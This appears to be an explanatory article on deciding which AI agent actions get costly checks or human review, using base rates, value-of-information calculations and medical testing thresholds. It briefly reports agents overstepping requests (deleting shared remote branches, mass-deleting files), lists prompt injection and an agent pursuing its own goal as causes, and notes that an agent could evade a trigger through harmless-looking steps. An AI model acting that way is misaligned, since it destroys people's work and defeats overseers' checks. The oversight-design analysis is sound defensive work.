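# When to spend costly oversight on an AI agent's decisions: triggers for verification and human review

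## What does it mean to check only the risky steps?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, such as by running commands, editing files, making payments, sending messages or passing work to other agents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses roughly this definition in its survey of agent use, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). An agent works on a task through a long sequence of actions, each depending on the result of the last, and the person who set the task rarely watches them all. Most of the actions are trivial, such as reading a file or running a test. A few can destroy or leak something, and some of those cannot be undone.

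A *check* is any costly examination of an action, before or after it takes effect, by a program, a second model or a person. Giving every action the best available check soon costs more than the agent saves, so anyone who oversees an agent has to choose which actions to examine. They usually use a cheap signal to pick out the actions that look risky, and reserve the expensive checks for those.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's internal incident log that illustrates most of the problem. A user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work within a software project. Developers keep some branches on their own machines (local) and others on a server that the whole team shares (remote). The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. The user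 may have meant only the local ones.

Whether that command does harm depends on facts that aren't in its text. If the team merged all the matching code branches months ago, the deletion is routine cleanup, but if one of them holds a colleague's unfinished work, that work may be lost. "Harmful" here means that the people affected would have refused the action had they known what it would do.

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, and any of them could explain the deletion. The agent may be overeager and go further than the user would approve in order to finish the job. It may make an honest mistake and treat shared code branches as its own. An attacker may have redirected it with instructions planted in a file or web page (prompt injection). Or the model may be pursuing a goal of its own. A check on the action doesn't need to identify the cause, because the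 remedy in each case is to stop the command.

### Check everything, check nothing, or check on a trigger

Under the first policy, a person approves each action. They review the deletion along with the hundreds of file edits and test runs around it, so they review everything less carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, but it does suggest that they approve out of habit. Reviewing every command also takes time, and Vorwerck's *Running auto mode in production* (2026) points out that it becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

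The second policy is to check nothing. The agent has full access, and the deletion runs as soon as the agent issues it. Few people would deliberately choose this for a shared server, but a policy of checking everything can lead them to it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe how users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, get frustrated with constant prompts and switch the restrictions off. Inside OpenAI, a sizable minority had written rules that allow any command beginning with the word "python", which covers nearly anything a program can do.

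The third policy uses a *trigger*, a rule or score that decides whether an action gets checked. The simplest trigger is a list of actions to check. For example, the default rules for Claude Code that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog include deleting remote branches under "Git Destructive" (Git is software that keeps track of code branches). Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a similar personal policy in which agents may restart a service without asking but must get fresh confirmation every time before deleting a code branch. A trigger can also be a number, such as a small model's estimate of risk, and actions that score above a cut-off are checked. Either kind of trigger must take little compute, because it runs on every action.

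A trigger flags some of an agent's actions for a check and leaves the rest unchecked. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, in which 720 went to an automatic reviewer and the reviewer refused 7.

*Escalation* means passing an action from one check to another that takes more resources, often review by a person. In the deletion example, a second model might compare the command with the user's request, be unable to tell whether "old branches" included the shared ones, and ask the user. According to Jarmak, escalation works only if a specific person is responsible for the decision, has evidence to base it on, and gives a verdict, and if the system specifies what stops in the meantime and what event restarts it. Without these, an escalation is only a notification, which can go unread while the agent continues.

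### How a trigger or a check can be wrong

If the deletion would destroy a colleague's unfinished work, letting it through is a *miss*, or false negative. Flagging or blocking it is a *false alarm*, or false positive, if every matching code branch was abandoned long ago.

Two rates describe how often each error happens. *Sensitivity* (Se) is the share of harmful actions that a check catches, and *specificity* (Sp) is the share of harmless actions that it lets pass. A trigger has the same two rates, based on which actions it flags. Engineers often quote the false-negative rate (1 − Se) and the false-positive rate (1 − Sp) instead. Either rate is easy to perfect if the other is ignored. A trigger that flags everything has 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity, while one that never fires has 0% sensitivity and 100% specificity.

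The last term is the *prior probability of harm* (p), the chance, estimated before any check, that an action is harmful. It depends on what we already know about the action. Across all of a coding agent's actions, p might average one in a thousand, but it is presumably much higher for a bulk deletion on a shared server after a vague request. If five in a hundred such deletions had caused harm in the past, 5% would be a sensible starting estimate for the next one.

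### Why it matters that harm is rare

In an invented example that is fairly favorable to the trigger, 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful, so p is 0.1%, and the trigger has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. It flags 9 of the 10 harmful actions and 1% of the 9,990 harmless ones, or about 100.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 100 | 109 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,890 | 9,891 |
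| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

So of about 109 flagged actions, 9 are harmful, or roughly one in twelve. The general formula is Bayes' theorem, which gives the chance that a flagged action is harmful:

P(harmful | flagged) = p × Se / [p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)]

With these numbers it is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999), or about 8%.

This result is useful because it cuts the number of actions to review from 10,000 to 109 and raises the share of them that are harmful from one in a thousand to one in twelve. If each review takes a person two minutes, the total time drops from 333 hours to less than four. But the reviewer will find nothing wrong in eleven of every twelve reviews, and one harmful action has gone through unreviewed.

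Better sensitivity would hardly help the reviewer. A trigger that caught all 10 harmful actions would still flag 100 harmless ones, and the share of real cases would rise only to 9%. Raising specificity from 99% to 99.9% would leave about 10 false alarms beside the 9 real cases, so nearly half the flags would be correct. Harmless actions are so numerous that even a small error rate on them can produce most of the flags. Sensitivity still determines how much harm gets through, so a designer cannot simply sacrifice it to reduce the number of flags.

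The argument is old in computer security. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Somebody who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson then considers a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day and has two attempted break-ins a day, each leaving traces in about ten records. Even a detector that caught every trace would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of the alarms would be real. Axelsson worried that a security officer faced with so many false alarms would soon learn to ignore every alarm.

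It is hard to say exactly how rarely real agents cause harm. SecurityBrief reported that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months, and about 1,000 of them set off moderate-severity alerts, many during deliberate tests. These figures count alerts and whole runs, so they do not give a value of p for single actions, but they do suggest that one in a thousand does not overstate how rare serious trouble is. A team also cannot judge from a false-positive rate alone whether its reviewers can keep up, because, as Jarmak notes, a rate of 1% means one false alarm in 100 harmless actions and 10,000 in a million.

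### What a check costs, and when it can happen

Checks vary widely in how much computation, time and human attention they use. A short program can list which of the matching code branches contain unmerged work almost instantly, with very little computation. A second model that reads the user's request alongside the command uses more computation and delays the agent by some seconds. A person may need only a minute to answer, but an agent working overnight has to wait until morning for that answer.

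Waiting for a decision also creates a design problem. If the agent keeps working in the meantime, Jarmak observes, a refusal may arrive after later actions have already built on the one under review. If the agent stops everything, one doubtful deletion holds up unrelated work.

Human attention is the hardest of these to increase. If people review every action at the same depth, their workload grows with the number of actions until they skim or the queue stalls. False alarms also take up attention, and they make reviewers less likely to believe the next flag. Whether a check is worth the effort depends on the value of information, meaning how much better the decision is likely to be with the check's result than without it.

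A check can come before the action, during the task or afterwards. Before the action, the system holds the delete command until it is approved or rejected. During the task, a monitor follows the run and can interrupt it, for example if the agent starts listing remote code branches when the user never mentioned the server. Afterwards, a reviewer reads the log, compares the server with its earlier state and restores anything that should not have been deleted.

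Checking after an action keeps nobody waiting, and it lets a reviewer work in batches and see the action's effects. If every action were easy to reverse, checking afterwards would often be the best choice. But a late check can only repair what is still repairable. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) frame this in terms of consent, arguing that an approval step comes too late once a payment has been made, a message delivered or a record changed. They conclude that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it justifies beforehand.

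Whether a command can be reversed depends on its surroundings as well as on the command itself. If the server keeps deleted code branches for a month, or a colleague still has a copy, someone can restore them, so a weekly review of the log is soon enough. If no copy exists, only a check before the deletion helps. Even when a command can be undone, its consequences may remain. In Shi and DiFranzo's example, a developer can reverse a faulty change to a shared project but can't recall a public release that other people have already copied.

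Checks during the task fall in between, and they work only if they happen before the damage is done. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a coding agent that allegedly deleted a developer's files at more than 450 a second, leaving little time for a person to notice and object. OpenAI's internal monitoring reviews actions after they happen, but SecurityBrief reported that lower latency could eventually allow it to check them first.

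Requiring a check before every irreversible action may not take many checks. Anthropic had a model classify 998,481 agent actions from late 2025 and early 2026, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, 10,000 actions would need about 80 checks, fewer than the 109 in the example above. The estimate comes from one company's traffic, about half of it software engineering, and the model judged each action without seeing the whole session. The estimate also leaves out harm that could be reversed but that nobody notices in time.

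When a check runs only if a trigger fires, the trigger can miss a risky step. For example, a deletion inside a maintenance script that looks routine may run unchecked. An attacker or the agent itself can also avoid the trigger by reaching the same result through steps that look harmless.

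## When is a check worth what it costs?

Checking the branch deletion is useful only if the result could change whether the overseer lets the command run. If they would allow it or block it whatever the check found, the check wastes time, however risky the deletion looks. So the value of information depends on the decision that follows the check, and we can calculate it.

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the method in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Ronald Howard developed it in a 1966 paper. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to AI agents that have to choose between acting on a vague request and asking the user what it means. In words, their formula is:

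Value of information = (expected utility of the best action after seeing the result, averaged over the possible results) − (expected utility of the best action now)

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and expected utility is its average over the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. A check lets the decision-maker choose a different action for each result, whereas without it one action has to serve for every case. The value of the result is the difference in expected utility between these two situations, and the check is worth doing if that value exceeds its cost.

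### The branch deletion in minutes of staff time

The figures in this example are invented. If the deletion is harmful and goes ahead, staff spend 1,000 minutes, or about two working days, rebuilding a colleague's lost work. If it is harmless and gets blocked, somebody has to notice and do the cleanup by hand, which takes 20 minutes. The other two outcomes take no extra staff time. A check takes 5 minutes and has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

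If the prior probability of harm is 1% and no check is available, running the command has an expected loss of 10 minutes (1% of 1,000) and blocking it has an expected loss of 19.8 minutes (99% of 20), so running it is better. Blocking is better only when 1,000p exceeds 20(1 − p), where p is the probability of harm. This requires p to be above 20/1,020, or about 2.0%.

A perfect check would remove the whole expected loss of 10 minutes, so it would be worth 10 minutes. For the imperfect check, the table splits the expected loss of each choice by the check's result.

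| Result of the check | Chance | Cost if run | Cost if blocked | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (looks harmful) | 5.85% | 9.00 | 0.99 | Block: 0.99 |
| Negative (looks harmless) | 94.15% | 1.00 | 18.81 | Run: 1.00 |
| Total | 100% | 10.00 | 19.80 | 1.99 |

A positive result raises the chance of harm from 1% to 15%, well above the 2.0% threshold for blocking, so the overseer blocks the command. A negative result lowers it to about 0.1%, and the command runs. The check reduces the expected loss from 10 minutes to 1.99, a saving of 8.01 minutes. It takes 5 minutes to run, so the net gain is 3.01 minutes.

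A shorter calculation gives the same number. On average, the check saves 9 minutes by catching harmful deletions (1% × 90% × 1,000) and loses 0.99 minutes through false alarms (99% × 5% × 20), for a net saving of 8.01 minutes. This shortcut works when the overseer would run the command without the check and would block it after a positive result.

If p is 0.1% instead, the expected loss from running the command is only 1 minute. A positive result raises the chance of harm to 1.8%, which is still below the 2.0% at which blocking becomes the better choice. The overseer should run the command whatever the result, so the 5 minutes spent on the check are wasted.

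These answers depend on rough inputs. If the harm is valued at 500 minutes instead of 1,000, the check at p = 1% is worth 3.51 minutes, which is no longer enough to justify doing it. Halving p has practically the same effect. Dong and colleagues ask a language model for their probabilities, which worked well in their tests with simulated users. But for rare harms, such estimates can't be expected to be accurate to within a factor of two.

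The value of a perfect check is an upper limit on the value of any real one. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, distinguish the expected value of perfect information, which would remove all uncertainty, from the expected value of sample information, which comes from one particular study. To choose which health research to fund, they recommend comparing the expected value of sample information with the study's cost. The expected value of perfect information is easier to calculate, because it needs no error rates, and it can rule out a check straight away. At p = 0.1%, even a perfect check would be worth only 1 minute, so a check that takes 5 minutes isn't worth doing. According to *Using social values in the prioritization of research*, the expected value of perfect information has also helped to identify when to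 stop monitoring and act in conservation.

### Can a free check ever do harm?

Information that takes no money, time or effort to get never has a negative expected value for an ideal reasoner. The philosopher I. J. Good published a short proof of this in 1967. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) traces the idea back through Raiffa and Schlaifer and the statistician Leonard Savage to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

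The table above shows the main idea of the proof. Someone who decides without the check has to pick one column and accept its total, 10.00 or 19.80, while someone who sees the result first can pick the lower entry in each row. The sum of the lowest entries can't be more than the total of any single column, because choosing the same column every time is always an option. Savage made the same point in writing that "the person is free to ignore the observation".

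The two sides are equal when the same column has the lowest entry in every row. At p = 0.1%, the entries after a positive result are 0.90 for running and 1.00 for blocking, so running has the lower entry in both rows and the check adds nothing. The lecture notes *Sequential Decisions* state that the value of an experiment is zero if and only if the evidence never leads to a different option. They also describe this value as the most anyone should pay for the experiment.

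The proof assumes that after the result comes in, the person will choose whichever option then has the highest expected utility, keep the same preferences, and update their beliefs by the rules of probability (Wheeler, *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*). Automated oversight often breaks the first assumption. Suppose a system blocks every action with a positive result, and nobody compares the remaining chance of harm with 2.0%. At p = 0.1%, false alarms then waste 1.00 minute per deletion on average, and missed harms add another 0.10. The total of 1.10 is slightly worse than the 1.00 from running every deletion unchecked, even if the check itself took no time. The ideal overseer avoids this loss by ignoring the positive result, which a rule that always blocks cannot do.

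Free information can also hurt a decision-maker when other people respond to what the decision-maker knows. Wheeler describes a game from a textbook by Martin Osborne in which two players each earn 2 if neither knows which of two situations they are in. If the second player learns which situation it is, and the first player knows that the second has learned it, the first switches to a safe move and the second earns at most 1.5. Oversight becomes a game of this kind if an agent, or someone attacking it, can find out what gets checked and adapt. Wheeler also argues that free information can hurt a lone decision-maker who holds a range of probabilities instead of a single number, because a result can widen the range. Anyone who estimates how often an agent causes harm probably holds such a range.

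The proof covers a single observation with a definite result, but a check may also return nothing usable. *Sequential Decisions* analyzes a test that either settles the question or leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the deletion example, suppose the overseer can ask a colleague, which takes 5 minutes and settles the matter three times out of four. At p = 1%, asking is worth 7.5 minutes (75% of 10), more than the 5 it takes. If the colleague doesn't know, p is still 1%, so asking a second person is also worth 7.5 minutes, regardless of the 5 already spent.

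The best plan is therefore to keep asking until somebody knows, which takes 1.33 questions and 6.7 minutes on average. Deciding in advance to ask exactly one person loses 7.5 minutes on average, and asking exactly two loses 10.6. The advantage depends on each person being equally likely to know. In a real team, one colleague's ignorance may be a sign that nobody remembers what the code branch was for.

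### The riskiest action may not be the one to check

In the deletion example, a higher chance of harm makes a check more valuable, but only up to a point.

| p | Best choice without a check | Its expected cost | Value of the check | Value minus 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Run | 1.0 | 0 | −5.0 |
| 1% | Run | 10.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| 2% | Block | 19.6 | 16.6 | 11.6 |
| 5% | Block | 19.0 | 13.1 | 8.1 |
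| 10% | Block | 18.0 | 7.1 | 2.1 |
| 30% | Block | 14.0 | 0 | −5.0 |

The check is most valuable when the probability of harm, p, is around 2%, where running and blocking the deletion have about the same expected loss and the overseer is least sure which to choose. At 30%, the check has no value because a negative result still leaves a 4.3% chance of harm, which is above 2.0%, so the overseer blocks the deletion whatever the check finds. The check's value falls to zero as p moves far enough from 2% in either direction, so a rule based on p needs a lower and an upper threshold.

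The check has zero value at 30% because it is too weak to change the decision. A more accurate check could still be worthwhile. If sensitivity were 99% instead of 90%, a negative result would lower the chance of harm to 0.4%, the overseer could safely run the command, and the check would be worth 10.3 minutes. The sensible choices for a very suspicious action are therefore to block it or to escalate it to a more accurate check. Repeating the weak check would probably be a waste of time.

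The value of a check also depends on the size of the harm. Suppose two actions each have a 1% chance of being harmful, but the harm would waste 1,000 minutes for the first and 100 for the second. Checking the first is worth 8.01 minutes, as before. Blocking the second is worthwhile only if its chance of harm is above 16.7%, and a positive result raises that chance to just 15.4%, so checking it is worth nothing. A trigger based only on probability would treat the two actions alike.

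### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Designers of software assistants faced a similar decision long before language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's incoming email and offered to schedule meetings. A text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the probability p that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut then chose between opening the calendar itself, asking the user first, and doing nothing.

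Horvitz's rule is to take the option with the highest expected utility. For acting, this is:

EU(act) = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

The expected utility of doing nothing has the same form, using the utilities of doing nothing when the user does and doesn't want help. On a graph with p along the bottom, each option is a straight line, and the lines for acting and doing nothing cross at a probability p*. Solving for it gives:

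p* = loss from acting when unwanted / (loss from acting when unwanted + loss from not acting when wanted)

Each loss is relative to the right choice in that situation. The 2.0% in the deletion example comes from the same formula with blocking in place of acting, which gives 20 / (20 + 1,000).

Asking the user adds a third line. If the user doesn't want help, asking is usually less annoying than opening a calendar, but if the user does, asking is a little worse than just helping. The line for asking is therefore flatter than the line for acting, and it is normally the highest of the three at intermediate probabilities. LookOut did nothing when the probability that the user wanted help was low, asked when it was intermediate and acted when it was high.

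The crossing points depend on the circumstances. An unwanted calendar is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should be more confident before it acts. It is less intrusive on a large screen, so the program can act with less confidence. Horvitz also found that people spent longer on long messages before they were ready for help, so LookOut waited longer when a message was long. For oversight, this means that the 5 minutes in the deletion example is only an average, and the same question may take up much more of someone's time if it interrupts difficult work.

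LookOut also let users set the cut-offs directly, without stating any utilities. Horvitz pointed out that such a cut-off still implies a set of utilities. A team can therefore test a trigger by asking whether it would defend the utilities the trigger implies. For example, a team that blocks actions only when the chance of harm is above 50% treats a harmful action as no worse than a needless block, and few teams would defend that for deletions on a shared server.

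Horvitz's calculation assigns a fixed utility to asking in each situation, which is reasonable when users are asked about their own wishes. That assumption fits the deletion less well, because the user knows what they meant by "old branches" but may not know that one of them holds a colleague's unfinished work. When the answer can be wrong, the calculation has to include its sensitivity and specificity, as a value-of-information calculation does.

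### When a fixed cut-off on probability is not enough

Most triggers in practice compare one score with one cut-off. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows when such a rule is optimal. The paper studies assistants that decide for themselves whether to offer help, so its p is the probability that the user needs help, but the mathematics also applies to oversight.

Their result covers a set of options whose expected utilities are all straight lines in p. If we can order the options so that each line's slope is at least as large as the one before, the best option only moves forward through that order as p rises, so fixed cut-offs on p are enough to choose between them. The deletion satisfies this condition. The expected loss is 1,000p minutes for running it, 6 + 99p minutes for checking it and following the result, and 20 − 20p minutes for blocking it. As p rises,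 the best choice moves from running to checking to blocking.

This depends on everything else staying fixed. Tang and colleagues conclude that a fixed cut-off on probability isn't guaranteed to be optimal unless the added value of intervening rises steadily with that probability and the action's other features either stay the same or are properly averaged out. For a real agent, those features vary. One action may put 1,000 minutes of work at risk and the next 100, a reviewer may be accurate on database changes but poor on payments, and a check at night takes longer than one in the morning. A cut-off can still be a fair approximation within a narrow class of actions, such as bulk deletions on one server, but a single cut-off for everything an agent does is much harder to defend.

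They also compare intervening now with waiting, which leaves the option to intervene later. For example, an overseer could let the agent list the remote code branches, which is harmless, and save the check for the delete command, when the list shows exactly which branches would be deleted. Checking the first step may have a positive value and still be a mistake, because the overseer could learn more at the same cost by checking the second.

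Tang and colleagues' model rules out some actions regardless of their expected benefit. The agent can't take an action that the user hasn't authorized, or one whose chance of causing a severe loss is above a set limit. The second rule helps because two risks can have the same expected loss but very different worst cases. A 1% chance of losing 1,000 minutes and a one-in-100,000 chance of losing a million minutes both have an expected loss of 10 minutes, but a small company might easily survive the first loss and not the second.

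### Ranking checks under a fixed budget

So far the rule has been to make every check worth more than it costs, but a team with one reviewer may not have time for all of them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the reviewer has 20 minutes and four actions are waiting.

| Action | Value of checking | Minutes needed | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete old code branches | 16 | 5 | 3.2 |
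| Change payment settings | 45 | 15 | 3.0 |
| Edit a shared configuration file | 12 | 5 | 2.4 |
| Email a customer list | 8 | 5 | 1.6 |

All four checks save more time than they take. With 20 minutes, the reviewer saves the most by working down the last column, checking the deletion and the payment settings and skipping the other two. The configuration file is therefore skipped, even though checking it would take 5 minutes and save 12.

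The reviewer's time runs out at a cut-off between 2.4 and 3.0 minutes of avoided loss per minute of review, and any cut-off in that range selects the same checks here. Economists call this the shadow price of the reviewer's time, and Tang and colleagues build it into their model as a multiplier on each limited resource. A trigger can apply the cut-off to one action at a time, without seeing the whole queue. For example, it would let a new action pass unchecked if the check would save only 2 minutes per minute spent. The cut-off should rise when the queue is long and fall when reviewers are idle, because a fixed one will waste review time on quiet days and overload reviewers on busy ones.

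Ranking checks by value per minute doesn't always find the best selection. With 15 minutes instead of 20, the reviewer would start with the deletion, have too little time left for the payment settings, and do the two smaller checks instead, for a total value of 36. Checking only the payment settings would have been worth 45. Computer scientists call finding the best selection a knapsack problem. Ranking by value per minute comes close to the best total when each check takes a small part of the available time, as is usually the case with a day of short reviews.

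Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested a ranking of this kind on answers written for users, rather than on agents' actions. They score each answer as follows:

Review value = risk × repairability × impact ÷ cost

Risk is the estimated chance that the answer is wrong, impact is how serious the error would be, and cost is the effort of reviewing the answer. Repairability, called "intervention affordance" in the paper, is how clearly the available evidence points to a specific correction. It is high for a wrong figure that a reviewer can correct from the cited table. It is low for an answer that overstates the scope of a finding, since the evidence may show that something is wrong without showing how to fix it.

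The test used 720 answers built from two public collections, one of questions about financial reports and one of scientific claims. Half the answers were correct, and each of the others contained one of five kinds of planted error. Only 144 answers, or 20%, could be reviewed. Two queues used the same risk score, but one ranked the answers by risk alone and the other by review value.

| Share of wrong answers | Ranked by risk | Ranked by review value |
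|---|---|---|
| Left unreviewed | 0.605 | 0.600 |
| Still exposed after repairs | 0.881 | 0.716 |

The queues were almost equally good at finding wrong answers. With 144 reviews and 360 wrong answers, any queue would have left at least 0.600 of the wrong answers unreviewed, and both were practically at that limit. However, about 102 of the wrong answers found with the review-value queue counted as repairable, compared with about 43 for the risk queue. The advantage persisted when Park and colleagues made errors rarer. With 5% of answers wrong, the share still exposed after repairs was 0.551 for the review-value queue and 0.632 for the risk queue.

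The experiment shows that two queues can be equally good at detecting errors and still differ in how much they fix. It is weaker evidence that this score would help a real team. Park and colleagues used the type of error to set repairability in the score and, through separate rules, in the outcome. A wrong number got the highest rating in the score and always counted as repairable, while a distorted scope got the lowest and never did. A queue that favors repairable types was therefore likely to do well on this measure. The advantage also disappeared when the researchers raised the ratings behind the repairability scores by 0.2, which left 0.888 of wrong answers exposed, compared with 0.881 for the risk queue. Every answer had the same review cost, so the main test didn't measure the effect of dividing by cost. No human reviewers took part, so it is unknown whether people would fix the errors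 that the rules counted as repairable.

Despite the improvement, the review-value queue left more error unreviewed when Park and colleagues weighted errors by severity (0.668 against 0.549). It caught nearly all the wrong numbers but none of the distorted scopes, which they had rated twice as serious.

This trade-off may be a bad one for an agent's actions. Park and colleagues gave credit only for correcting an answer, not for withdrawing it. But an overseer who checks a delete command before it runs can prevent the harm by blocking it, without repairing anything. Repairability matters more in reviews after the action, so checks made beforehand would do better to replace it with the chance that the check changes the decision.

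## How do doctors decide whether to order a test?

A doctor who suspects a disease can leave the patient untreated, start treatment, or order a test and act on the result. An overseer who doubts an AI agent's delete command can likewise run it, block it, or check it first. Doctors have had a formula for this choice since the 1970s, and researchers have followed thousands of patients to measure how much disease goes undetected when doctors use a rule to choose whom to test.

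The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out the formula in two papers. In 1975 they considered a doctor who has no further test to order and must decide whether to treat. Their second paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), added the option of testing first.

### One threshold without a test, two with one

Let b be the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and l the loss from treating a patient who doesn't, both compared with giving no treatment. If the probability of disease is p, the expected utility of treating is:

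EU(treat) = p × b − (1 − p) × l

Giving no treatment has a utility of zero on this scale, so treating is better when p is above l / (l + b). This is Horvitz's formula for p* with different letters. For an agent, harm corresponds to disease and blocking corresponds to treatment. In the deletion example, b is 1,000 minutes and l is 20 minutes, so the threshold is 2.0%, as before.

*Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) traces this way of weighing errors to Charles Sanders Peirce, who in 1884 calculated the average profit from tornado forecasts. Peirce considered only cases where people take no precautions unless they get a warning. Pauker and Kassirer also covered patients so likely to be ill that the doctor would treat them without a test, which is why their model has an upper threshold as well as a lower one.

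Suppose a test has sensitivity Se, specificity Sp and cost c, and the doctor treats only after a positive result. Sick patients who test positive gain b, healthy patients who test positive lose l, and everyone bears the cost of the test:

EU(test) = p × Se × b − (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) × l − c

The lower threshold is the value of p at which testing is exactly as good as doing nothing. Setting EU(test) to zero and solving for p gives:

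Lower threshold = [(1 − Sp) × l + c] / [(1 − Sp) × l + Se × b]

The upper threshold is the value of p at which testing is exactly as good as treating straight away. Setting EU(test) equal to EU(treat) gives:

Upper threshold = [Sp × l − c] / [Sp × l + (1 − Se) × b]

Below the lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the upper one, should treat without testing. *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds* (Kohn, 2009) makes the same comparison in expected costs, as the earlier table for the branch deletion does.

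With the figures from that example (a 5-minute check, 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity), the lower threshold is 6/901, or 0.67%, and the upper one is 14/119, or 11.8%. The check is worth doing when the probability is between the two.

With the same numbers, checking a harmless deletion loses 6 minutes on average compared with running the command, 5 for the check and 1 for the occasional false alarm. Checking a harmful one saves 895 minutes, so the check breaks even at one harmful deletion for every 149 harmless ones. Compared with blocking the command, checking a harmless deletion saves 14 minutes, while checking a harmful one loses 105 because the check misses one in ten. Here the check breaks even at one harmful deletion for every 7.5 harmless ones.

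If the check took no time, the range would be wider, from 0.11% to 16%. At 0.11%, a positive result raises the chance of harm to 2.0%, and at 16%, a negative result lowers it to 2.0%. Outside that range, no result could change the decision. Because the check takes 5 minutes, it isn't worth running near either end of the range, where the result could change the decision but the gain would be too small.

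*Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* describes a clinic's treatment decisions both with and without a rapid test. Where malaria is common and there is no test, a fever alone is enough reason to treat a child, because the disease can kill and the drug is fairly cheap. A rapid test replaces the single threshold for treatment with two, and the clinician has to decide whether to test before deciding whether to treat.

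### Why both thresholds fall when the harm is worse

The next table changes one figure at a time. The first column of percentages shows the point at which blocking becomes the better choice if no check is available.

| | Block if no check is available | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 2.0% | 0.67% | 11.8% |
| Harm ten times worse (b = 10,000) | 0.20% | 0.07% | 1.4% |
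| Needless block ten times worse (l = 200) | 16.7% | 1.6% | 63.8% |
| Check takes 15 minutes | 2.0% | 1.8% | 3.4% |
| Sensitivity of 99% | 2.0% | 0.61% | 48.3% |
| Specificity of 99% | 2.0% | 0.58% | 12.4% |

When the harm is ten times worse, both thresholds fall. The lower threshold falls because catching a harmful deletion saves ten times as much, while an unnecessary check still wastes 6 minutes, so it makes sense to check actions that are much less likely to be harmful. The upper threshold falls because the check still misses one harmful deletion in ten, and each miss now takes 10,000 minutes to repair. Blocking still wastes only 20 minutes, so it becomes better than trusting a negative result at a much lower probability of harm.

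Worse harm therefore means checking some actions and blocking others. A deletion with a 0.1% chance of harm, which could run unchecked under the original figures, now needs a check. If the chance is 5%, the overseer should now block the deletion outright instead of checking it.

Worse harm also does little to justify a slower check. The check is most valuable at the 2.0% threshold, where its value under Böttcher and Felder's formulas is (Se + Sp − 1) × b × l / (b + l), or 16.7 minutes with the original figures. Making the harm ten times worse raises this only to 17.0 minutes. The overseer can always block the command and lose at most 20 minutes, so a check that takes 20 minutes is never worthwhile, however much work is at risk. A long review makes sense only when a needless block also wastes a lot of time. If that loss, l, were 200 minutes, the check could be worth up to 142 minutes.

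Doctors seem to lower their thresholds for sicker patients, as the formulas recommend. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, review an experiment in which clinicians in South Africa decided whether to test or treat imaginary patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. The clinicians' choices implied that they would treat a stable hospital patient with suspected tuberculosis outside the brain if the probability of the disease was above 79.6%, and an unstable patient if it was above 3.4%. Using the accuracy of a common laboratory test, the researchers calculated that testing made sense at probabilities between 8.2% and 97% for the stable patient, and between 0.08% and 23% for the unstable one.

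In 2006, Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed running the calculation in reverse, by holding the probability of disease fixed and asking which balances of benefit and harm would make a test worth using. If a deletion has a 1% chance of being harmful, the 5-minute check is worth doing as long as the harm would take between about 670 and 13,800 minutes to repair. A team that can't say whether it would lose two days of work or two weeks can still be confident that the check is worthwhile.

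### Deciding whom to scan for a lung clot

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot lodged in an artery of the lung. It can kill, but its main symptoms, breathlessness and chest pain, have many other causes. A CT scan with injected dye can show the clot. Before ordering one, doctors usually measure D-dimer, a substance in the blood that rises when the body breaks down a clot. A low level makes a clot unlikely, but a high level means little by itself, since age, infection, cancer and pregnancy also raise it. The symptoms and the blood test together are the trigger, and the scan is the expensive check.

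When CT scanners became widely available, doctors started to scan many more people. *How to Combat Over-Testing for Patients Suspected of Pulmonary Embolism* (Roy, Moumneh and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 25% of the patients doctors tested in the 2000s had a clot, compared with around 5% in the most recent trials. In the United States, the number of diagnosed clots rose by 80% between 1999 and 2006 with little effect on deaths, while presumed complications from blood-thinning drugs rose by 71%. Some of the extra clots were probably too small to need treatment.

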